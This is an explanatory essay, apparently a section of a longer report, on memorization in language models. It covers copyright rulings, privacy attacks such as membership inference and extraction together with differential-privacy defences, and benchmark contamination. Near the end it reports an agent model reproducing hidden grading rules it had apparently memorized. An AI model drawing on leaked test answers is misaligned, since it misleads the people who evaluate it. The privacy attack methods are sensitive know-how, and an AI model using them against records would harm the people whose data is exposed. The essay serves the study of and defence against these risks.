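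American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized. In 2025, federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books can be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither judge found compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' books. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey* considered memorization only as something that might harm the market for the books.

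In the book study, memorization varies so much between the plaintiffs' books that an average over all of them would be wrong for both Kadrey and Coates, two of the plaintiffs. Kadrey's novel had almost no coverage in any of the models, but Llama 3.1 70B has largely memorized Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, at least when tested with long prompts.

Courts have also rejected the opposite inference, that a model's outputs copy a work because the work was in its training data. In May 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed that argument in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case about a music generator. Lemley and Cooper explain that American law requires an output to be substantially similar to the particular work, which training alone doesn't establish.

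They expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* and probably doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*. Books that can be extracted only in fragments, or only after hundreds of attempts, would be hard cases. (Lemley has represented the defendants in several of these lawsuits, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients in the field by July 2026.) This test resembles the requirement that extraction succeed within a realistic number of attempts. It would exclude most of *The Da Vinci Code* from the legal definition of a copy, even though the weights show signs that the text was memorized.

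If a court found a copy of a book in the weights, each download of the model could count as distributing the book. Statutory damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per infringed work, and a court could order the developer to destroy the model. However, Cooper and colleagues think class actions are poorly suited to such claims. Class members must share the same legal and factual issues, but memorization varies between models and even between books by the same author.

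## Privacy: average attack scores and the most exposed records

A model can harm someone's privacy even if nobody extracts text from it. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV. This kind of attack is called membership inference. The most reassuring evidence about it comes from Morris and colleagues, who found that its success on the average text falls toward chance as the training data outgrows the model's capacity.

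### A law for the average text

Their attacker computes the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is below a fixed cutoff. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right with the share of training texts it finds. On their scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

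The score falls along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows. For passages of 64 tokens, their fitted law works out at roughly

score = ½ × [1 + 1.34 / (1 + e^(0.52t − 1.13))]

where t is the number of training tokens per parameter. (The formula printed in the paper divides capacity by dataset size, which would make the score rise with more data. With the fraction turned over, it reproduces the dataset sizes in the paper's own checks.) At 10 tokens per parameter, the predicted score is already down to 0.51. Morris and colleagues note that developers now use 100 or more tokens per parameter, where the law predicts pure chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 1,900.

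They checked the law on two larger models, choosing dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed, 125 million weights | Observed, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law's predictions are good at both ends and 4 to 9 points too high in the middle. These errors don't weaken the reassurance, because the attack did worse than predicted.

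The law covers text without duplicates and describes the overall result across all passages. It also assumes the attacker applies the same cutoff to every text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this attack wrongly flags so many texts as training data because some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard, whether or not the model trained on them. A licence notice, for example, has a low loss either way, while an unusual page may still have a high loss after the model has stored much of it.

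### Why a score near chance can hide certain exposure

Suppose an attacker has 20,000 patient records, half of which were in a model's training data. The attack identifies 10 of the 10,000 training records (0.1%) with near certainty and does no better than chance on all the other records. It gets those 10 right and about half of the other 19,990, for a total of about 10,005 out of 20,000, an accuracy of 50.025%.

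Another attack could reach the same accuracy by doing very slightly better than chance on every record. It would reveal almost nothing about anyone, whereas the original attack seriously exposes ten patients.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a different measure: the share of training records that an attack correctly flags (the true-positive rate) when the share of outside records it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) is fixed at 0.1% or lower. If the attacker in the example may wrongly flag only one of the 10,000 outside records, the attack finds about 11 training records, while guessing finds one.

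The limit on the false-positive rate has to be low because outsiders usually far outnumber the people in a dataset. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who checks 100,000 people to find the 100 whose records a hospital used would wrongly flag about 1,000 people. Carlini and colleagues found that most earlier attacks performed poorly under a strict limit.

The likelihood-ratio attack was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, and models each group's scores on that record with a bell curve. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the target model's score.

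Suppose reference models encode the choir's page at 3.0 bits per token when trained without it and 2.7 when trained with it, give or take 0.1 in each case. A result of 2.7 from the model under attack is then about 90 times as likely if the page was in its training data as if it wasn't. For a licence notice that takes 0.5 bits per token whether or not the models trained on it, the ratio stays near 1. The attack therefore accounts for how hard each text is to encode, which a fixed cutoff can't do.

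### The stronger attack on language models

Training many reference models takes so much compute that for years nobody tried this attack on sizable language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. In their main tests, each model made one pass over 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts a score of 0.50.

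Hayes and colleagues report the AUC, the score used earlier for the attacks on Hubble's planted texts. The model with 85 million weights was the most exposed, at 0.699, and the one with 489 million was the least, at 0.547, but there was no steady trend by size. AUC and F1 are different measures, and the two groups used different web text, so their results can be compared only roughly. But guessing scores 0.5 on both scales, so the law is probably reassuring at least partly because the attack behind it was weak.

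Even the strong attack was not very successful on average. Hayes and colleagues got an AUC above 0.7 only under less typical conditions, especially when they repeated data. Against a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although the model processed the same number of tokens. Against a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

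Dataset size had a less regular effect than the law predicts. Hayes and colleagues trained models with 140 million weights for one pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The attack's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for both the smallest and largest datasets. A single pass over 50,000 texts probably trains the model too little for it to store much.

The attack can also be unreliable on individual texts even when its average score is stable. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models on the same data, changing only the order of the texts, and attacked each one. The AUC was always close to 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of the training texts were split so evenly across models that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. This may be because a text that came late in one run came early in another, giving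 the model more time to forget it.

An attacker who correctly names such a text is partly lucky, so a positive result is weaker evidence about that text than the average suggests. The instability should not reassure the person concerned, because a developer releases one model, and the text may have come late in that model's training run.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on released models, using attacks that needed much less compute. These studies compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, so the attacks could succeed by detecting a text's age. With matched controls, such attacks often do only slightly better than guessing.

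### Measuring the most exposed record

A true-positive rate over a whole dataset is still an average. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a program called "name and shame", which outputs only whether one particular person's record is in its data. The program passes the usual evaluations, and its result improves with each record added to the test, even though the person it targets has no privacy.

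Real classifiers have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues studied networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 4% of the training pictures. When they used 20,000 networks to calculate a separate rate for each picture, the rate for the most exposed picture was 99.9%.

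The figure covers thousands of networks trained on different halves of the data, so this picture's exposure was not an accident of a single run. Few other pictures were as exposed. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed pictures, the true-positive rate was 63%. The worst cases included a bird sitting on a car, a boat on land and people labeled "truck". According to Feldman's long-tail theorem, an accurate classifier has to memorize these kinds of examples one by one.

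Few developers can train 20,000 networks for an audit. Aerni and colleagues got nearly the same result with 64 networks by planting 500 mislabeled pictures and measuring the attack on those alone. They used this test, with attacks adapted to each case, on five published or commonly used defences with no mathematical guarantee. The defences leaked about ten times as much as the usual evaluations had indicated.

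All of this evidence comes from one dataset of small images, and nobody has measured a large language model record by record in the same way. The gap between 4% and 99.9% may be a different size in language models. But an average score would have the same flaw there, because pooling records hides the differences between them.

### Removing exposed records exposes others

If a few records carry most of the risk, a developer could find them with an audit and delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They ranked all 50,000 training images by how often the attack succeeded on them, removed the 5,000 most vulnerable and retrained.

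Before the removal, the attack found 1.5% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It had found only 0.1% of the 45,000 pictures that remained, so the removal should have lowered the detection rate to 0.1%. After retraining, the detection rate was 0.6%. The removal reduced the overall rate but exposed some pictures that had been safe.

The average capacity argument suggests that deletion freed storage, which the network then used to memorize other pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing the deleted pictures with 5,000 from another collection, each with a random label. The network could fit these only by memorizing them, so they should have used up the freed storage. The other pictures stayed about as exposed as they were without the replacements.

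The better explanation is that an odd picture stands out less when the network has also trained on similar but stranger ones. In one case, removing 10 carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have their data removed from a model can therefore make other people easier to identify, and that an attacker could request deletions for this purpose.

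Duplicates can also hide one another, just as copies elsewhere keep a document's counterfactual memorization low. But if two copies enter or leave the data together, the attack becomes easier because the attacker has to distinguish zero copies from two instead of zero from one.

### Membership and extraction are different risks

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that a model can resist membership inference without resisting extraction, and vice versa. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. Auditors often treat resistance to membership inference as a sign that a model won't reproduce its training data.

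Suppose training raises the probability of a standard email footer from 40% to 50%. Anyone can extract the footer, but it is very hard to tell whether a particular copy of it was in the training data. If training instead raises the probability of an unusual letter from 10^-40 to 10^-25, the increase is easy to detect with good reference models, but nobody will get the model to write the letter.

Two extreme cases are more convincing than the formal proofs by Liu and colleagues, which compare upper limits on membership and extraction attacks. A program that always prints the same famous poem, whatever its training data, reveals nothing about membership, yet anyone can extract the poem. The name-and-shame program completely reveals its victim's membership but can't print any of the record.

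Experiments agree that a text's risk of membership inference can differ from its risk of extraction. In some of Morris and colleagues' models, membership inference scored 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to their membership attack and how easy it was to extract. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 after further training on the Enron emails, the texts that were easiest to extract included form emails and boilerplate, which a membership audit can miss. The two risks looked more closely related when the membership attack used the raw loss, because raw loss directly reflects how probable the text is.

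Liu and colleagues propose rating a model by its most extractable passage instead of its average one. They count the attempts an attacker would need if the service let users adjust how it picks tokens. A token that ranks third among the model's predictions has at most a one-in-three chance of being picked, because two others are at least as likely. If 45 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and the other five rank second, the chance of generating the whole passage is at most 1/2^5, or one in 32. Real attackers would usually need more attempts, since they don't know the ranks.

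### A guarantee for every record

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any record, however unusual it is. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every choice of D, D′ and S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

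The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, a record can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This allowance must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can correctly identify any given training record more than about 0.27% of the time. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 300%, so a model can have a formal guarantee and still let an attacker identify someone's record almost every time.

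The guarantee also limits extraction of secrets, despite the separation that Liu and colleagues describe. An attacker's chance of recovering a text is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the record, plus δ. With ε = 1, the limit for the seven unpredictable digits of the choir treasurer's number is about 2.7 in 10 million, plus δ, provided only one record contains the number. The bound does little to protect a famous poem, because the chance of producing it without that record is already high.

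The usual method for private training limits how far each example can move the weights in a step, then adds random noise. Strong guarantees require a lot of noise, which reduces the model's accuracy. Aerni and colleagues also tested the method with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. It still protected the most exposed pictures better than any of the five other defences at similar accuracy. A developer who can't accept the accuracy loss needed for a meaningful guarantee may therefore still benefit from the method, but would have to test the protection rather than prove it.

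Google used this method to pretrain VaultGemma, one of the models that Noor and colleagues later fine-tuned. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. At its release, it was the largest openly available language model pretrained this way. Its developers acknowledge it is less useful than models trained without the guarantee, but they expect the gap to narrow.

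### Copies weaken the guarantee

Differential privacy protects individual records, and in language models a record is often a fragment of text. If k records contain the same telephone number, all k must be removed to remove the number. Each removal can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, so together they can multiply it by up to e^(kε). The guarantee for the telephone number is therefore weaker, with kε in place of ε and a larger δ.

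With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten. Attackers recovered almost every detail of Hubble's planted biographies at 16 copies, where the factor would be about 9 million, a limit so loose that it rules out practically nothing. The actual leak may be much smaller than this upper limit. But to guarantee ε = 1 for someone mentioned in 16 records, a developer has to train with ε = 1/16 per record, which takes far more noise.

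If those records are differently worded pages, deduplication misses them. Protecting the person then requires treating all of the pages as a single record, but nobody has a reliable list of which pages on the open web mention whom.

### Why rare groups pay more

The same arithmetic shows that the loss of accuracy falls on singletons. Suppose a singleton has one of ten equally likely labels, and nothing else in the data helps predict which. Classifiers trained without it label it correctly 10% of the time, and with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training on it can raise that to at most 27%.

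For a kind with five examples, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the guarantee no longer prevents the classifier from learning the label. Noise may still make the label harder to learn, but the strict limit applies only to the rarest kinds. In the Zipf example from Feldman's theory, where 17% of the training examples are singletons, a classifier with a guarantee of ε = 1 would mislabel at least 73% of those singletons. That would add about 6 percentage points to a lowest achievable error of 15%.

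Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in experiments, differential privacy lowers accuracy most for groups with little training data. People in those groups are also among the most exposed without it, so they face a choice between a model that may reveal their records and one that works less well for them. Collecting data from more people like them eases both problems.

Differential privacy may also lead models to make false statements, as the title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) suggests. A model that can't store the contents of a single record has to guess or decline to answer when asked about them.

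### What regulators ask

European data protection law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use. This leaves less room for the Hamburg Commissioner's general thesis that language models store no personal data.

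An average attack score does not measure how exposed the most vulnerable records are. If a model's training data covers 10 million people and an attack identifies 0.1% of them with near certainty while guessing on the rest, its AUC is 0.5005. A developer could truthfully report that, to two decimal places, the attack does no better than chance, even though it identifies 10,000 people.

A person who complains to an authority needs evidence about their own data, such as an extraction test with matched controls. A developer making a claim about everyone needs either an audit of the most exposed records that tests both extraction and membership, or a guarantee with a small ε that treats all of a person's data as one record. The developer would need to repeat an audit each time they delete people's records and retrain, because the deletions can expose someone who was safe before.

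## Benchmark contamination and what test scores mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are public, so copies of them can end up in training data. A few thousand questions are a tiny part of the training text, so by the average capacity argument they should get only a tiny part of the model's storage. An answer key is small enough to fit in that part, so the argument doesn't show that these copies matter little.

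### How little storage an answer key needs

MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions with four options each. Recording each correct answer takes 2 bits, so the whole answer key takes about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. That is roughly a ten-millionth of the capacity of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

The model also has to recognize each question. Suppose it stores a 40-bit fingerprint for each one, which is enough to distinguish about a trillion texts. The answer key and the fingerprints together take 590,000 bits, about two millionths of the model's capacity. Storing the whole test word for word would take only 17 millionths, at 100 tokens per question and 3 bits per token.

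Even if the model divided its capacity equally among its training tokens, at 0.017 bits each, a 100-token question that occurs once would get 1.7 bits, almost enough to store the answer.

### Planting copies of a test

The arithmetic shows that a model has room for the answers, but not that training puts them there. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy of a question could raise accuracy. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how the effect depends on model size and the amount of training. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into web text, repeating different groups between 4 and 144 times, and kept out 10,000 other questions as matched controls. They calculated the inflation in scores as accuracy on the planted questions minus accuracy on the controls.

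They measured training in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter. According to a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, that ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The last two rows of the table come from *Train Once, Answer All*, which repeated the experiment with far more training text (210 billion tokens). Bordt led both the original experiment and the repeat, so the repeat is not an independent check.

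| Model size (weights) | Training tokens per parameter | Copies of each question | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 56 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.6 billion | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 774 million | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 124 million | 40 | 12 | 18 |
| 124 million | 300 | 12 | Too small to detect |
| 1.5 billion | 140 | 4 | About 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 140 | 144 | 19 |

The first two models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, and the larger one gained four times as much from the planted questions. More training text reduced the effect until it disappeared. For the 774-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could raise the score by up to 3 points, although the planted text would make up only 0.003% of the training data.

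In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a test that requires written solutions. Its test set contains 5,000 competition problems, about 1.4 million tokens including the solutions. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the set. Even the smallest model had room for the set, which takes up 3.4% of that model's capacity at 3 bits per token.

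Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the problems solved hardly more of them than models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none, even after 316 copies, so they had learned particular strings. However, models this small can't do competition mathematics anyway, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something general from the same copies.

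The average loss on the reference solutions responded much sooner than the scores. For each number of copies, the researchers fitted the curve

loss = E + A/K^α

where K is the amount of computing used in training, A and α are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For uncontaminated text, E was 3.59. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy of the test got below that. By this estimate, one copy helps more than any amount of additional training on clean text. The estimate extrapolates a long way from five small model sizes, with one training run for each combination of size and copies, so the exact limit is doubtful. The drop in loss from a single copy doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

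### How models forget test questions

More training text could reduce inflation either by keeping the model from storing the answers or by making it lose them later. To find out which, Bordt and colleagues planted questions only during an early stretch of training, between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and then continued on clean text. After another 20 tokens per parameter, scores on every group of planted questions were still inflated. After another 100, scores were no longer inflated for any group, including the questions planted 144 times.

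By then the model had trained on 140 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* used the same ratio, and 144 copies spread over the whole run left scores inflated by 19 points. Its model was about twelve times larger, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Forgetting also required new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the planted questions shrank at first, then levelled off. In a larger test, they inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. This raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of the gain, though about 2 points remained on two of the four benchmarks.

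Weight decay is part of the explanation. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ, and the direct contribution of any earlier update shrinks by the same factor. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of that contribution is left after 100,000 steps.

Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot planted questions faster than this, so they used the decay to estimate forgetting in training runs too expensive to repeat. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The method is rough because an early update also affects all the later ones. They warn against applying their results to privacy, since models may forget unique strings more slowly than test questions.

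### When a stray copy matters

Bordt and colleagues conclude that individual test questions probably don't matter in many recent training runs, which use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues call the size of the effect a threat to evaluation. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, because the advantage from the copies also shrank when Schaeffer and colleagues trained their contaminated models longer on fresh text.

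The size of the model relative to its data accounts for much of the difference. Meta trained all three Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That is more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 11 times for the 70-billion-parameter model, but only about twice for the 405-billion-parameter model. The largest model is therefore the most likely to retain the same stray copies, and its scores usually attract the most attention.

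As with popular novels, a larger crawl may bring in more copies of a popular benchmark. Developers usually end training with a stage called post-training, which uses curated questions and answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on models from NVIDIA, warns that this data can include copied, paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. Little training on other text follows, so the model has less opportunity to forget those questions.

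The effect of contamination on a score also depends on the form of the answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, four copies of multiple-choice questions raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model by 11 points. Up to ten copies of MATH left a model of almost the same size near its baseline. Weak memorization can change which of four options a model picks, but to recite a solution the model has to get a long series of tokens right.

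Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula. The loss on the t-th token of a stored solution is roughly e + a/t^b, so it falls as the model gets further into the solution. Adding up these losses gives the probability of completing all T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−[sum of e + a/t^b for t = 1 to T])

If e is above zero, the sum grows in proportion to the length, and long solutions are practically impossible to recite. If e is close to zero and b is greater than 1, the sum levels off, and the model has a fair chance of finishing a solution of any length. In between, the chance falls slowly towards zero as solutions get longer. More copies move a model from the first case towards the second.

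Choosing tokens more randomly disrupts recitation. In the most contaminated models, sampling at the model's own probabilities instead of always taking the top token cut scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 in models trained on few copies of the benchmark. This could help expose recitation, but a model that solves problems by reasoning also makes more mistakes under random sampling. Nobody has shown that the method can distinguish recitation from reasoning in large models.

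### What the usual checks miss

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for strings that also occur in benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens. It reports that contamination is rare in the training data, but that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

A low rate in the training data doesn't mean a low rate in the benchmark. *FLUX* (2026) reports benchmark text in 243 of about 62 million documents and calls this negligible. But 117 of those documents contained 322 matches with MMLU questions. If these were all different questions from the test set, they would make up 2.3% of it. The first figure divides by the size of the web sample, which has no bearing on the score. (The developers removed the documents before training.)

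Paraphrased test questions are a larger gap in contamination filtering. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which pose or solve the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming contest problems from CodeForces. They then tried filters described by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

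Some of this may not be contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise any programming course might include. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, its accuracy on a different coding test, HumanEval, rose from 55% to 67%, so the model had probably learned some programming.

They got a more worrying result with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Training on exact copies of half the questions raised accuracy from 66% to 87.9% on those questions and to 87.3% on the other half. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. A researcher who used the untrained half as the control would estimate the inflation at 0.6 points and miss about 21 more. The inflation figures from Bordt and colleagues and *Train Once, Answer All* depend on such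 comparisons, so they may be too low, although the models in those studies were trained on much less test material.

Looser filters can remove too much. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined training problems for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and found that most of the items a loose similarity threshold would have removed were not contamination. Many of the problems shared a template, with the same scenario but different numbers.

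Even an accurate measure of average inflation can hide a lot of recall. Suppose a model can answer a share a of the questions by skill and remembers the answers to a share r. If the remembered questions are typical, memory helps only with those the model would have got wrong, so

inflation = r × (1 − a)

If a model has 50% accuracy, 1 point of inflation means that it has memorized 2% of the answers. At 90% accuracy, it has memorized 10%, or about 1,400 MMLU questions. The same average inflation therefore corresponds to more memorized answers in a more accurate model.

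### Cases in mathematics

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest cases of contamination. The researchers gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%, so the wording was not predictable enough to explain Qwen's result. On problems from AIME, an annual American competition, the Qwen model completed 6 of the 30 from 2024 but none of the 30 from 2025. This comparison is small, but the 2025 problems are close to a matched control for the 2024 ones.

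The contamination also affected research on training methods. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall stored answers. Arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove their explanation, but it gives good reason to check such findings on new problems and other models.

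*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more extensive recitation in base models, which have not had post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, then produced other test questions and answers that were not in the prompt, often in the order of the test set. Over many prompts, it recited 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 96% of HumanEval with the reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble". The order suggests that the model had trained on the test files themselves rather than on scattered quotations.

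Among the other models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 74% of HumanEval and DeepSeek's model 9%. Dilution had not prevented the models from memorizing these tests, whatever its effect on stray copies.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. But a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. Judging from the published figures, ERNIE solved about 92% of the GSM8K questions it recited and 86% of those it didn't. If the questions it didn't recite weren't in its training data, contamination added only about 5 points to its GSM8K score. If they were, which a failure to recite can't rule out, the inflation could be larger. The adjusted scores show that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of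 the four.

### Cases in coding

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. The original fixes are public, so ordinary training data can include them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. An automated tester had questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The tester had access to the answers, so its questions could have contained hints, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited part of the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

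OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks the models could recite or how much this raised their scores. The benchmark also had faulty tasks. Of 138 that one of OpenAI's models often failed, 59% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of these tests require details that the task never mentions, so a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that only fixes the bug. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

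*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much contamination affects scores. It first tests whether a model can complete distinctive code from a project, which suggests that the model trained on that project. It then checks whether the task's fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. This method was fairly accurate on models with known training data. Leaving out the flagged tasks reduced most leading systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth. The reduction was 40% for systems from 2023 but 5% for those from 2025, so newer systems seem to depend less on remembered fixes. The remaining tasks may be harder than the flagged ones, which would make the estimate too high.

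Newer agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, show signs of having memorized grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that requires a harmony in the style of Bach but specifies no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When it solved tasks normally, apparent hidden rules appeared in its output in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier Kimi model. An automatic judge made these counts, and some rules may be guessable, but four exact ranges are hard to explain without exposure to the test.

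### What recall cannot explain

A model can't recall an answer that nobody has written down. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right with web access and 92% without it.

The researchers can't rule out all leaks, because some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions. Many of the problems also adapt published calculations, so a model can draw on methods it has memorized. The agents did almost as well on average without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the agents have memorized much of the literature. Physicists also rely on remembered formulas, and a model that knows the formulas still has to work out the new result.

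Solving previously open problems is even stronger evidence of ability, because no training set could have contained the solutions. Chandra and colleagues point to several open mathematics problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Contamination can therefore make a particular score misleading without casting doubt on whether AI models have real ability. But one model's success doesn't show that another model's scores are reliable. On the same physics problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54% right with web access.
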